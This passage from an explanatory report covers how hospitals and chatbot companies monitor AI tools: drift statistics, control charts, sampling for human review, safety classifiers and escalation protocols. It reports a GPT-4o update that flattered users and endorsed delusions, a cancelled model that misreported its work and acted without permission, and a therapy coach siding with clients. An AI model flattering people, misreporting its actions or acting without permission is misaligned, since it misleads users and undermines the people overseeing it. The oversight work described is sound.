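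Hospitals can monitor substitutes in the meantime, beginning with the data that enter the system. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current mix of cases with the baseline mix. Staff divide cases into categories, calculate the following quantity for each category and add up the results:

(current share − baseline share) × ln(current share ÷ baseline share)

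Suppose people over 65 sent 30% of messages at baseline and send 55% now. The population stability index (PSI) is 0.25 × ln(0.55 ÷ 0.30) for the older group plus −0.25 × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.70) for the younger group, or about 0.26. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives a PSI above 0.25 and an accuracy gap of more than 10% between subgroups as examples of alert thresholds.

An alert of this kind means that the patients have changed, but the tool may still rate them correctly. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose separate statistical tests for a change in the data and a decline in performance, designed so that staff need to establish the right answer for only a limited number of cases. Conversely, Kore and colleagues, whose work El Arab's team reviewed, found that imaging data could drift in clinically meaningful ways without an obvious fall in overall performance, so steady average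 performance is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

Another substitute is the tool's own uncertainty. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes a monitoring model that estimates the uncertainty of a brain-bleed detector's result for each scan and immediately warns the radiologist when confidence is low. The detector can be wrong even when its confidence is high, so these warnings do not replace later checks against the diagnosis.

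Radiologists' signed reports are available within hours and can stand in for the final diagnosis. Rohren and colleagues used such reports to monitor a brain-bleed detector, and linked differences in its false alarms to the scanner's manufacturer and to image artefacts. They also documented a probable case of automation bias. If a radiologist accepts the tool's mistake, the report matches the tool's output, and the comparison counts the mistake as correct. A second reader who has not seen the AI's output avoids this problem but adds work. For a tool that assesses skin lesions, Thomas and colleagues combined second readings by consultants with a search for patients who came back, since a return visit can reveal a cancer the tool missed.

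Successful use of a model can distort the outcome data used to evaluate it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without help. Nurses act on the alerts and prevent 40 of those deteriorations. Only 20 patients then deteriorate, so an analyst who looks only at outcomes would count 80 false alarms instead of 40. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, the new version might rate similar patients as low-risk, and nurses would then stop treating them early. Kim and colleagues showed that monitoring that accounts for this feedback loop can prevent harmful retraining. Schinkel and colleagues avoided the loop by monitoring a tool in real time while withholding its outputs from clinicians, but a hospital that relies on a tool every day cannot easily do the same.

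### A worked control chart

A control chart helps staff decide whether a bad month reflects a real change or ordinary variation. They plot the error rate each month and investigate when it crosses a limit, which is often three standard deviations from the baseline. For the message tool, suppose nurses check 400 randomly chosen messages a month against the baseline error rate of 8%:

standard deviation = √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 400) = 0.0136, or about 1.36 percentage points

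upper limit = 8% + (3 × 1.36%) = about 12.1%

The hospital would expect about 32 errors a month and would investigate if the nurses found 49 or more. The table gives the approximate chance of finding 49 or more in any one month for different true error rates, assuming that errors occur independently.

| True error rate | Chance of crossing the limit in a month | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
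| 8% (no change) | 0.2% | About 40 years (a false alarm) |
| 10% | 8% | About 12 months |
| 12% | 46% | About 2 months |
| 15% | 95% | About 1 month |

The chart is therefore good at detecting a sudden collapse but poor at detecting a small, lasting decline. If the tool handles 8,000 messages a month, a rise from 8% to 10% means 160 more wrong ratings a month, or nearly 2,000, on average, before the chart raises an alarm. If staff also investigate whenever the rate stays above the baseline for eight months in a row, their chance of catching this rise within eight months goes up from about half to about 70%. They could also check more messages, since checking 1,600 a month would lower the chart's upper limit to about 10%.

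Even with more checking, the overall error rate can stay within its limit while errors rise sharply for a small group of patients. Suppose 40 of the 400 messages come from patients writing in a second language, and the error rate for these patients triples to 24% while staying at 8% for everyone else. The overall rate is then 9.6%, well below the limit. A separate chart for the 40 messages would have an upper limit of about 21%, and the group's measured error rate would exceed it in about two months out of three. But if the hospital kept 20 such charts, chance alone would cause roughly one false alarm a year.

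The chart also counts every error equally, so 32 missed heart attacks would look the same as 32 coughs rated too urgent. It cannot show whether 8% was acceptable in the first place. Its result holds only if the checked messages are representative of the rest, which depends on how the hospital selects them.

### From a breach to a correction

An alarm is useful only if someone has to respond to it. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement reports that some organisations assign each model to three people: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. Together they have the knowledge that an investigation needs, but sharing the role could diffuse responsibility, as Gaube and colleagues warned. Ngwu's framework calls for a single named clinical owner, supported by an oversight group with authority to restrict, pause or withdraw the tool. Naming one person seems safer, provided that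 this person can get help from a data scientist and an IT professional.

Suppose the nurses find 53 errors in March, a rate of just over 13%. The owner would first check whether the measurement is sound, because a new nurse with stricter standards could produce the same result. The owner would then look for changes in the patients, the software and the hospital's other systems. The team finds that an update to the patient app has begun to cut off long messages, and that many of the errors involve chest symptoms mentioned near the end of those messages.

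The owner could send all long messages straight to a nurse until the IT staff repair the app, then run the tool silently for two weeks before restoring it. Retraining the model would not fix this fault, because the model never received the missing text. If the model itself had deteriorated, the hospital or provider could recalibrate its scores, move the cut-off between urgent and routine, retrain it, or restrict the tool to patients for whom it still works. The hospital should suspend the tool if staff cannot contain the danger while they investigate, and withdraw it if no correction restores an acceptable result or if it no longer helps. It should decide on these thresholds before launch, because once the department depends on the tool, staff have a reason to defend it.

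Few researchers have observed this cycle in a working hospital. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, published in July 2026, El Arab and colleagues screened 628 records and included 18 studies, which they divided into five kinds of evidence:

- monitoring of systems in live clinical use
- silent trials and similar evaluations, in which the system produced outputs in real time but did not guide care
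- research on methods for detecting drift, recalibrating and retraining
- tests of robustness and safety relevant to deployment, including tests at other hospitals
- studies of governance, implementation, staff readiness and human factors

Only a few studies provided live or near-live evidence. The direct evidence came mainly from high-income countries and disproportionately from radiology, and none of the 18 studies was a prospective trial of an intervention. The studies of large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) tested safety before deployment, so they offer no direct evidence about monitoring such models in routine care.

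El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring results were easier to act on when hospitals had linked monitoring to governance, the capacity to respond and procedures for correcting problems. Cook and colleagues, for example, changed the rules that sent scans to a tool, repaired technical faults and replaced models. The finding is based on a pattern in what the studies described. Nobody had compared patients' outcomes in hospitals with and without such procedures, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Still, it is hard to see how monitoring could help patients without some procedure for correcting the problems it finds.

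The team's earlier review, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, covered 25 reviews and found that they consistently recommended monitoring, but with little standardisation of methods, action thresholds, fairness checks or corrective responses. Cost is part of the reason. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement says most health systems lack the staff or funding to monitor comprehensively, and Keyes and colleagues also name cost as an obstacle for those with limited resources. A small hospital may do better to monitor its two riskiest tools properly than to maintain a dashboard for 20 if staff have no time to read it.

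### Incident reports

Statistics are slow to reveal a rare error that causes serious harm, but an incident report can bring a case to the owner the same day. Under Ngwu's framework, the hospital decides before launch how staff should report incidents and who reviews them. A useful report would include the time, software version, input, output, what the reviewer did and what happened to the patient. Useful reports would also cover near misses, such as a heart attack that the message tool rated as routine but a nurse happened to catch.

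The owner can then look for other cases with the same features. If one message failed because the app cut it off, the owner can search for other shortened messages and may find patients who are still waiting. The hospital should also send the report to the provider, who may have received similar reports from other hospitals and can correct the fault for all of them. Some researchers call this "algorithmovigilance", after pharmacovigilance, which includes collecting reports of side effects from medicines.

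Reports are a poor measure of how often a system fails. Staff report only what they notice, and in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, most participants did not notice that the AI had deteriorated. A rise in reports may mean more errors, or only that a manager has encouraged reporting. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) concludes that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own for generative AI in health. If a department has no reports, the tool may be safe or staff may have stopped looking for errors, and the only way to find out which is to check routine cases.

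### Monitoring a consumer system

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* divides monitoring between the developer, who tracks drift and stability, and the organisation that adopts the product. The adopter of a professional tool evaluates safety within clinical work, while the adopter of a consumer product evaluates users' safety and how they use the product. A chatbot company often fills both roles, so there may be no separate organisation, such as a hospital, to find problems the developer missed.

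Complaints and thumbs-down ratings reach the company quickly and in large numbers. They are best at revealing faults that users can recognise, such as a rude or useless answer. The man in the invented case who accepted a wrong suggestion of indigestion had no reason to complain, and someone whose chatbot encouraged a delusion might even give it a thumbs-up.

A company can also calculate safety rates, such as the share of conversations about self-harm in which the chatbot failed to mention a crisis line. Even a low failure rate can affect many people. If a fault gave dangerous advice to one in 10,000 of the more than 300 million people who bring health questions to ChatGPT each week, it would affect about 30,000 of them. The measured rate also depends on how the company finds the relevant conversations. If it uses a safety classifier (a separate model that scans for signs of danger), the calculation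 leaves out any conversations the classifier misses, so a worse classifier could make the product look safer. People can estimate the share it misses by reading some of the conversations it did not flag.

A model's behaviour can change sharply when the company updates it. Before a full launch, the company can run the same test conversations on the old and new versions, release the new one to a small group of users, and compare the results. OpenAI did all of this in spring 2025 and still released a model that it had to withdraw within days.

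### How OpenAI released and withdrew a GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

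The fault arose in training. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse.

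Before launch, the model's results on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on harm by malicious users and also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of launch review.

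Expert testers also talked to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these subjective doubts and the favourable measurements. It launched the update because users in the test had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The measurements were weaker evidence than they appeared because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged it by that approval too. A model that had learned to please people would do well on the test because of the same behaviour that made it unsafe. The testers had an advantage because they judged the conversation on something other than their enjoyment of it.

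OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Few hospitals could correct a fault for so many people so quickly. But the rollback could not undo decisions that people had already made on the model's advice.

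OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as deception, hallucination (making things up), unreliability and unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a launch in its launch reviews, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it promised to tell users about even subtle changes in future.

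A later case suggests that the change had some effect. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Drawing on the Wall Street Journal, Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was less prone to laziness, but was also less consistently honest about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. In this case, OpenAI did not let the improvement outweigh the behavioural problems, though one cancelled release cannot show how consistently it applies its rule.

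### When the provider changes the model

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because it controlled the model. A hospital or app company that builds a service on someone else's model may be unable to do this. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, which concerns tools that draft notes from consultations, points out that vendors update prompts, settings and the underlying models. It says healthcare organisations must therefore monitor continuously, track versions and use repeatable tests.

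The deployer has the most influence before it signs the contract. It can ask for notice and a description of each change, time to test the new version and continued access to the old one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* also recommends using procurement to divide monitoring duties between provider and deployer. According to *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, the FDA allows manufacturers of some medical devices to describe planned changes, and how they will test them, in a predetermined change control plan submitted with the original application. A hospital can ask to see that plan, but approval of a type of change does not show that the new version will work on the hospital's own patients.

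When an update arrives, the deployer can run both versions on a fixed set of local cases. Suppose the old message tool makes 24 errors on 300 test messages and the new one makes 18. The update may have corrected 16 old errors and introduced 10 new ones. A clinician should read those 10 messages before the hospital accepts the update, because a new failure to recognise chest pain could matter more than all 16 corrections. Tests of language models need repeated runs, since the same message can produce different answers. The hospital should also keep its own record of when the version changed and set a new baseline, or its control chart will mix results from two systems.

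One language model may support dozens of tasks in the same hospital. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes monitoring the capabilities these tasks share instead of monitoring each task separately. For instance, if discharge letters, referral letters and message replies all depend on summarising records, a drop in the quality of summaries would be a warning about all three. This saves work, but a general test could miss a fault that appears only in children's discharge letters. The proposal therefore keeps individual monitoring for uses above a certain level of risk.

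If the new version fails its tests, the deployer can delay the update, limit the tool to tasks that still work or return to the old version. These options disappear once the provider retires the old model. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that some ChatGPT users considered GPT-6.2 inferior to the model it replaced. An individual user can complain or choose another chatbot, but a hospital would have to approve the replacement, find another supplier or go back to working without the tool. It can work without the tool only if it still has enough nurses to read every message in time.

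## Choosing which cases a person reviews

When an AI system handles more cases than reviewers can read, the organisation has to decide which ones they see. It can choose cases at random, sample more heavily from groups where it expects problems, or select the cases that a safety classifier flags. Each method finds problems that the others tend to miss, so the organisation also has to decide how to divide reviewers' hours among them.

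### Random samples

A simple random sample gives every case the same chance of selection. It is the most direct way to estimate how often a system fails, and the control chart for the message tool relied on one. A random sample can also reveal a fault nobody expected, because reviewers don't have to guess where to look.

It is poor at finding rare harms. If a harm occurs in a share p of cases and reviewers read n cases, the chance that they see it at least once is:

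1 − (1 − p)^n

If each case has probability p of containing the harm, all n reviewed cases are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one contains it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a harm in 1 of 10,000 cases, 1,000 reviews have a 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%, chance of including at least one case with the harm.

| How often the harm occurs | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 reviews | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
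|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | About 300,000 |

At five minutes each, 30,000 reviews would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year and a half of one person's work. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every harm they read. If they recognise only 70%, they need about 43,000 reviews.

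The formula does not include the total number of cases, so a promise to review 1% of conversations means little unless the total is known. A clinic with 5,000 messages a month would read 50 of them, while a company with 50 million would read 500,000.

If reviewers find no harm in n cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). For example, after 1,000 reviews that find no harm, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000 cases.

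An organisation can review every case at first and move to random samples once it has ruled out common faults. The Utah Department of Commerce describes this approach for an AI system that renews psychiatric prescriptions for the company Legion. A physician must check the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy, with a target of more than 99% agreement, and then the company moves to monthly random samples. These targets allow at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Even a perfect record over all 1,250 requests would be compatible with an error rate of about 1 in 400. Utah limits the harm such errors could do by barring the system from starting new drugs, changing doses or prescribing controlled substances.

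### Samples weighted towards risk

Reviewers find more harm per hour if they read more of the cases where harm is most likely. Suppose the message tool makes 20 dangerous errors in 8,000 messages a month, and 14 of them are in the 800 messages that mention chest pain, breathlessness or fainting. Nurses who check 400 messages at random would find one dangerous error on average. If they check 300 of those 800 messages and 100 of the other 7,200, they would find about five.

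However, the weighted sample distorts the error rate. Five dangerous errors in 400 messages looks like a rate above 1%, when the true rate is 0.25%. Staff can correct for this by counting each reviewed message once for every message it represents. Each of the 300 represents 2.7 messages, and each of the 100 represents 72. The corrected estimate is right on average but unstable, because one dangerous error among the 100 adds 72 to the monthly total. A hospital that also wants a reliable control chart therefore needs a larger random portion.

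Weighting the selection towards riskier cases works only as well as the guess about which cases are riskier. In the hypothetical example where the patient app cut off long messages, many of the lost words described chest symptoms. If the hospital had looked for high-risk messages by searching the shortened text for chest pain, it would have put those messages in the low-risk group.

The best evidence for giving higher-risk cases more human review comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored from 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, while every mammogram in the comparison group had the standard two readings. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the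 AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the comparison group, and did 44% less reading.

The number of cancers found does not show how many the arrangement missed, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared rates of interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. HealthDay (2026) reports that the trial randomised 105,934 women and that the rates were 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without. The trial showed, as intended, that the new arrangement was no worse, but chance could explain the small difference in its favour. The radiologists also used the AI's findings as they read, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of those findings from the benefit of allocating readers by risk. Every woman still had at least one human reader,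 and chatbot companies offer their users far less human review than that.

A high-risk group can still leave out many cancers. In the retrospective study of different AI versions, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening but only 44.5% of interval cancers. A second reader could not have found all the interval cancers, because some grow after screening. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, so a software update can change who gets a second reader.

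An organisation can also use risk to choose which outputs a person checks before they take effect. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes this for medication instructions that an AI system rewrites in plain language. Automated checks compare each text with the prescription data and measure its readability. If the dose differs or the text is too hard to read, a reviewer must approve it before the patient sees it. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez have built the system but have not reported tests with users, so it is not yet known how well the checks identify instructions that a reviewer would reject.

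### Alerts from a safety classifier

A safety classifier gives every message a score and sends a reviewer those above a threshold. Its sensitivity is the share of dangerous messages that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags by mistake. Suppose that 1,000 of a million messages are truly dangerous, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%:

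dangerous messages flagged = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

harmless messages flagged = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

total alerts = 900 + 9,990 = 10,890

share of alerts that are real = 900 ÷ 10,890 = about 8%

dangerous messages missed = 1,000 − 900 = 100

The classifier correctly clears 99% of harmless messages, but these outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so reviewers would dismiss about 11 false alarms for every real alert.

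Even an excellent classifier can raise mostly false alarms when dangerous conversations are rare. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports a test of the classifier used with Sona, a mental health chatbot, on dialogues that clinical experts had labelled. The classifier flagged all 58 dialogues with active suicidal thoughts and only two of the 309 with no sign of a crisis. If one conversation in 1,000 were dangerous, a classifier with those rates would raise about 6,500 false alarms per million conversations, and about 13% of its alerts would be real.

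Danger may be rarer on a general chatbot than in the worked example. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, only about 4% of the same classifier's alerts would be correct. Even so, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company said it had to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations.

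Models that predict suicide have an even harder task. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a review of 17 such models, most of which separated high-risk from low-risk people well. Yet in most of them, no more than 1% of the people marked as high-risk died by suicide. Recognising a worrying message is easier than predicting a death, so this figure doesn't show how accurate chat classifiers would be, but they face the same difficulty because they also look for something rare.

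With a given classifier, an organisation can move the threshold to reduce false alarms or missed dangers, but not both. The table shows three settings for the million messages. The middle row is the worked example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Alerts | Share that are real | Dangerous messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
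| Low | 98% | 5% | 50,930 | 2% | 20 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 10,890 | 8% | 100 |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 1,699 | 41% | 300 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 200 more dangerous messages and produces about 46 extra alerts for each. Lowering it again, from middle to low, catches another 80 but produces about 500 extra alerts for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a missed message and on what else the reviewers could do with the time.

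The low threshold could make people less safe, because reviewers who see one real alert in 50 are likely to become less attentive than those who see one in 12. If reviewers recognised 95% of real alerts at the middle threshold, they would find 855 dangerous messages. If the extra false alarms reduced that rate to 80% at the low threshold, reviewers would find 784, despite reading almost five times as many alerts.

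A second classifier can reduce false alarms. Ash, the consumer app for psychological support, uses a fast model that flags messages broadly and a slower language model that checks the flagged messages. If such a check removed 90% of the false alarms in the worked example and kept 95% of the real ones, reviewers would have about 1,850 alerts to read, nearly half of them real, but missed messages would rise from 100 to 145.

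A classifier also misses any kind of danger that its designers did not train it to find. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations", so a classifier that reads one message at a time may miss them. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that, in simulations, chatbots often failed to detect the indirect language typical of adolescents. It found almost no research on how well deployed consumer chatbots detect suicide risk as a conversation unfolds.

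### Finding what the classifier missed

In the worked example, the classifier leaves 989,110 messages unflagged, and 100 of them are dangerous. That is about 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 random reviews would have only about a 10% chance of finding any. Reviewers would do better to sample the roughly 40,000 messages that score between the low and middle thresholds. Of these, 80 are dangerous, or 1 in 500, so 1,000 random reviews there would have an 86% chance of finding at least one. This search would miss the other 20 dangerous messages, which score below the low threshold.

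A different model may find some of the cases that a safety classifier misses. *Beyond Simulations* reports an audit of 20,000 Ash conversations, drawn at random from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model judged each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinicians then read the conversations that the model had flagged but Ash's safety classifier had not, and confirmed 80 missed cases.

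Ash's conversational model had still offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80, and the other three concerned self-injury. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours that stood for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag it, but the conversational model recognised it and offered help.

The threshold for review also changed during the audit. In September 2025, clinicians read all 276 conversations that the judge had flagged at least once and the classifier had missed, and confirmed 45 as real cases. This was more work than they could sustain, so for the December batch they read only those that the judge had flagged at least three times out of four. They confirmed 35 of 68, which raised the share of real cases from 16% to 51%. The stricter rule seems to have had little downside, because all three failures to offer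 crisis resources had been in conversations that the judge flagged three or four times.

Finally, clinicians read a random 600 of the 20,000 conversations without knowing what either system had flagged. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.5% of conversations. The judge had also flagged all six, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash.

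### Grow Therapy's three layers

Scult and colleagues describe how Grow Therapy combined live alerts with weighted and random samples to oversee its AI coach for therapy clients. The three-layer system covered the coach's 352,649 conversations.

The company calls its first layer preventive design. Under instructions written by psychologists, the coach should help clients reflect and practise skills, but must not diagnose, recommend medication or manage a crisis. Staff test new versions on simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that they are taking more of a medicine than their doctor prescribed. A language model scores the results, and clinicians compare a sample of its scores with their own.

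Real-time monitoring, the second layer, sends each client message to two language models at once. One writes the coach's reply, while the other independently checks for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychotic symptoms, violence by a partner and medical emergencies. If the concern is mild, the coach asks about the client's safety and suggests support. If it is serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows the US 988 crisis line number and notifies the treating therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

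In the third layer, continuous quality assurance, another language model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read a selection. They prioritise conversations that set off a safety alert and read a larger share of those with low scores or unusual length. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations as a baseline for judging the automated scores.

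Through this review, Grow Therapy found two faults. The safety model was classifying panic-like symptoms as a crisis and interrupting clients unnecessarily, so staff adjusted its thresholds. The coach was also siding with clients in their conflicts with other people when it should have helped them examine their own part. This was the kind of sycophancy that OpenAI's launch tests had missed in GPT-4o. Reviewers traced it partly to the coach's memory, because the coach adopted the client's view more when it could draw on a longer history, so staff shortened the memory. Scult and colleagues report, without giving figures, that later evaluations showed improvement on both faults and that the new thresholds did not reduce detection of serious concerns.

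These findings are useful, and safety alerts alone would probably have missed the second. When the coach flatters a client about a quarrel, the client shows no sign of danger and may enjoy the conversation.

The evidence for the selection method is weaker. Clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations flagged for low automated scores as in unflagged ones. That ratio does not measure how many poor conversations the method misses. Suppose the model flags 100 of every 1,000 conversations, and 20% of those are poor, compared with 5% of the other 900. The ratio is four to one, but the model misses 45 of the 65 poor conversations.

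Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, another advises it, and the fifth is working with it on research, so they know the system well but have an interest in its success. The paper has no comparison group, so it cannot show that clients came to less harm than they would have with fewer layers, a different selection of cases or no coach. It also does not test the claim that clinicians who read everything would miss more, which rests on older research into vigilance. The paper does not report how many conversations clinicians read or how many dangerous ones the safety model missed. It does show that a company can run such a system at this scale and find real faults with it.

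### The pilot in which 8% triggered an alert

To employ enough reviewers, a provider needs to know how many alerts to expect. For *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) paid 125 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to use an early version of a chatbot for two weeks, with its classifier set to high sensitivity. Ten people, or 8%, triggered an alert. A clinician reviewed each alert within two hours, and none needed a phone call. Five alerts concerned possible self-harm. Those participants had mentioned things such as fear of death during a panic attack or feeling like a burden, but none had expressed suicidal thoughts.

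The figure is a rate per person, and the rate per message is much lower. A typical participant had 157 exchanges with the chatbot, which suggests roughly 20,000 exchanges in total, or one alert for every 2,000. A service with a million similar users would still receive 80,000 alerts a fortnight.

Real users would vary more than the pilot's participants. The researchers excluded anyone who reported thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks, had a serious mental illness or was already in therapy. That was prudent for an untested product, but it removed the people most likely to set off a real alert. A service open to everyone should therefore produce more alerts, including more that take longer than a quick reading to resolve. The pilot also cannot show how often the classifier misses danger, because few people likely to write a message signalling danger took part. Graupensperger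 and colleagues say the workload with higher-risk users still needs testing.

The Sona study included such people. In its second phase, 172 of 650 participants with at least mild symptoms, or 26.5%, triggered an alert over 30 days. The comparison with 8% is rough, because the period was longer and 234 of the 284 alerts came from a questionnaire that asked everyone about thoughts of death or self-harm. The other 50 came from conversations. The questionnaire also identified the one person whom clinicians assessed as having acute suicidal thoughts. Asking every user a direct question may therefore find people whom a classifier would miss, although some will not answer honestly if they know that a stranger may call. Glasner and colleagues could not measure how many disclosures the classifier missed in real use, because clinicians looked for missed cases only among people who had already triggered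 an alert.

### People whose cases nobody reads

The EDPS objects that sampling can leave people unprotected. Reviewers see a sampled case after the decision has taken effect, when it may already have caused harm. Errors in cases that aren't sampled may go unnoticed, leaving the people affected with no immediate remedy. The danger is greatest when the system works worse for a particular group.

The delay affects the people in the sample too. If a nurse discovers three weeks later that the message tool rated a heart attack as routine, it is probably too late for that patient. The discovery mainly helps later patients, who benefit from the fix whether or not anyone reads their messages. A random sample is therefore less unfair to the people it leaves out than it first appears, provided the organisation acts on what it finds.

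Live alerts are different because they can bring help to the person concerned. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 dangerous messages come from people writing in a second language, and the classifier catches 60% of these but nearly 92% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is still 90%, but it is almost five times as likely to miss a dangerous message from these users as one from anyone else. It will keep missing them as long as they write in the same way, whereas each new random sample gives everyone another chance of being selected.

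The EDPS proposes that organisations choose samples that represent different groups, review more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, use the findings to improve the system and train its operators, and be open about how they select cases. A random sample can miss faults that affect a small group. If 2% of users belong to a language group, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of them. A fault that affects 5% of that group would have a 64% chance of appearing among those 20, but would almost certainly appear if reviewers read 300 of the group's cases.

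Reviewers have limited time, so an organisation has to reserve some of it for high-risk cases and some for cases that fairly represent different groups. Otherwise, urgent alerts will tend to take up the time needed for routine reading that could reveal a neglected group. Disclosing how the time is divided lets outsiders challenge the division, although a company may have reason to withhold the exact thresholds for review from users who want to evade them.

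None of the four remedies gives an individual a way to have a case reviewed. Organisations can partly address this: when a reviewer finds a fault, they can search the unsampled cases for it, as they would after an incident report. They can also let people request a review themselves, though this helps only those who suspect that something is wrong. Legion's system in Utah, for example, must pass a patient to a human clinician whenever the patient asks for one.

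## Written protocols for approval, override and escalation

When a case reaches a reviewer, someone has to decide what to do, often within minutes. A written protocol for approvals, overrides and escalations lets the organisation make as much of that decision as possible in advance.

### What a usable protocol states

A protocol should be clear enough for a new member of staff to follow on a first night shift. It therefore has to state:

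- the trigger, meaning the event that starts the protocol
- the responsible person
- the time limit for that person to act
- the actions that person may take without asking anyone
- the record to keep
- what happens if nobody responds in time

An instruction to "escalate concerning messages promptly" fails this test because it does not define a concerning message, name the person responsible or set a deadline. For the invented message tool, the hospital could instead write, "If a message mentions chest pain, the duty nurse phones the patient within 15 minutes." As with monitoring, it is safer to send escalations to one named person than to a shared inbox.

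The time limit for reviewing replies determines how many staff a service needs, because the service can hold only as many conversations as its doctors can review in time. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule for Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan Health. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the conversation.

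The list of permitted actions should let a reviewer override an output without a manager's consent, since the Polish advisers who were nominally allowed to override rarely had a real choice. Record-keeping can also discourage a tired reviewer from overriding if approval takes one click and an override takes a paragraph of explanation. The hospital needs those explanations to monitor the tool, but it could let reviewers pick a reason from a short list and make the paragraph optional.

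Sending missed alerts to a second person can reduce the number that go unanswered, though organisations may be tempted to leave out this step because it assumes that their own staff will fail. If the person on call missed 5% of 10,000 alerts, 500 would go unanswered. If those 500 then went to a second person who also missed 5%, only 25 would. This calculation assumes that the two people miss alerts for unrelated reasons. If both phones depend on the same hospital network, one fault can stop alerts from reaching either person.

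### A suicidal message in two settings

The two sample protocols below are invented. A real service would need clinicians, lawyers and people who have been through a crisis to review its version.

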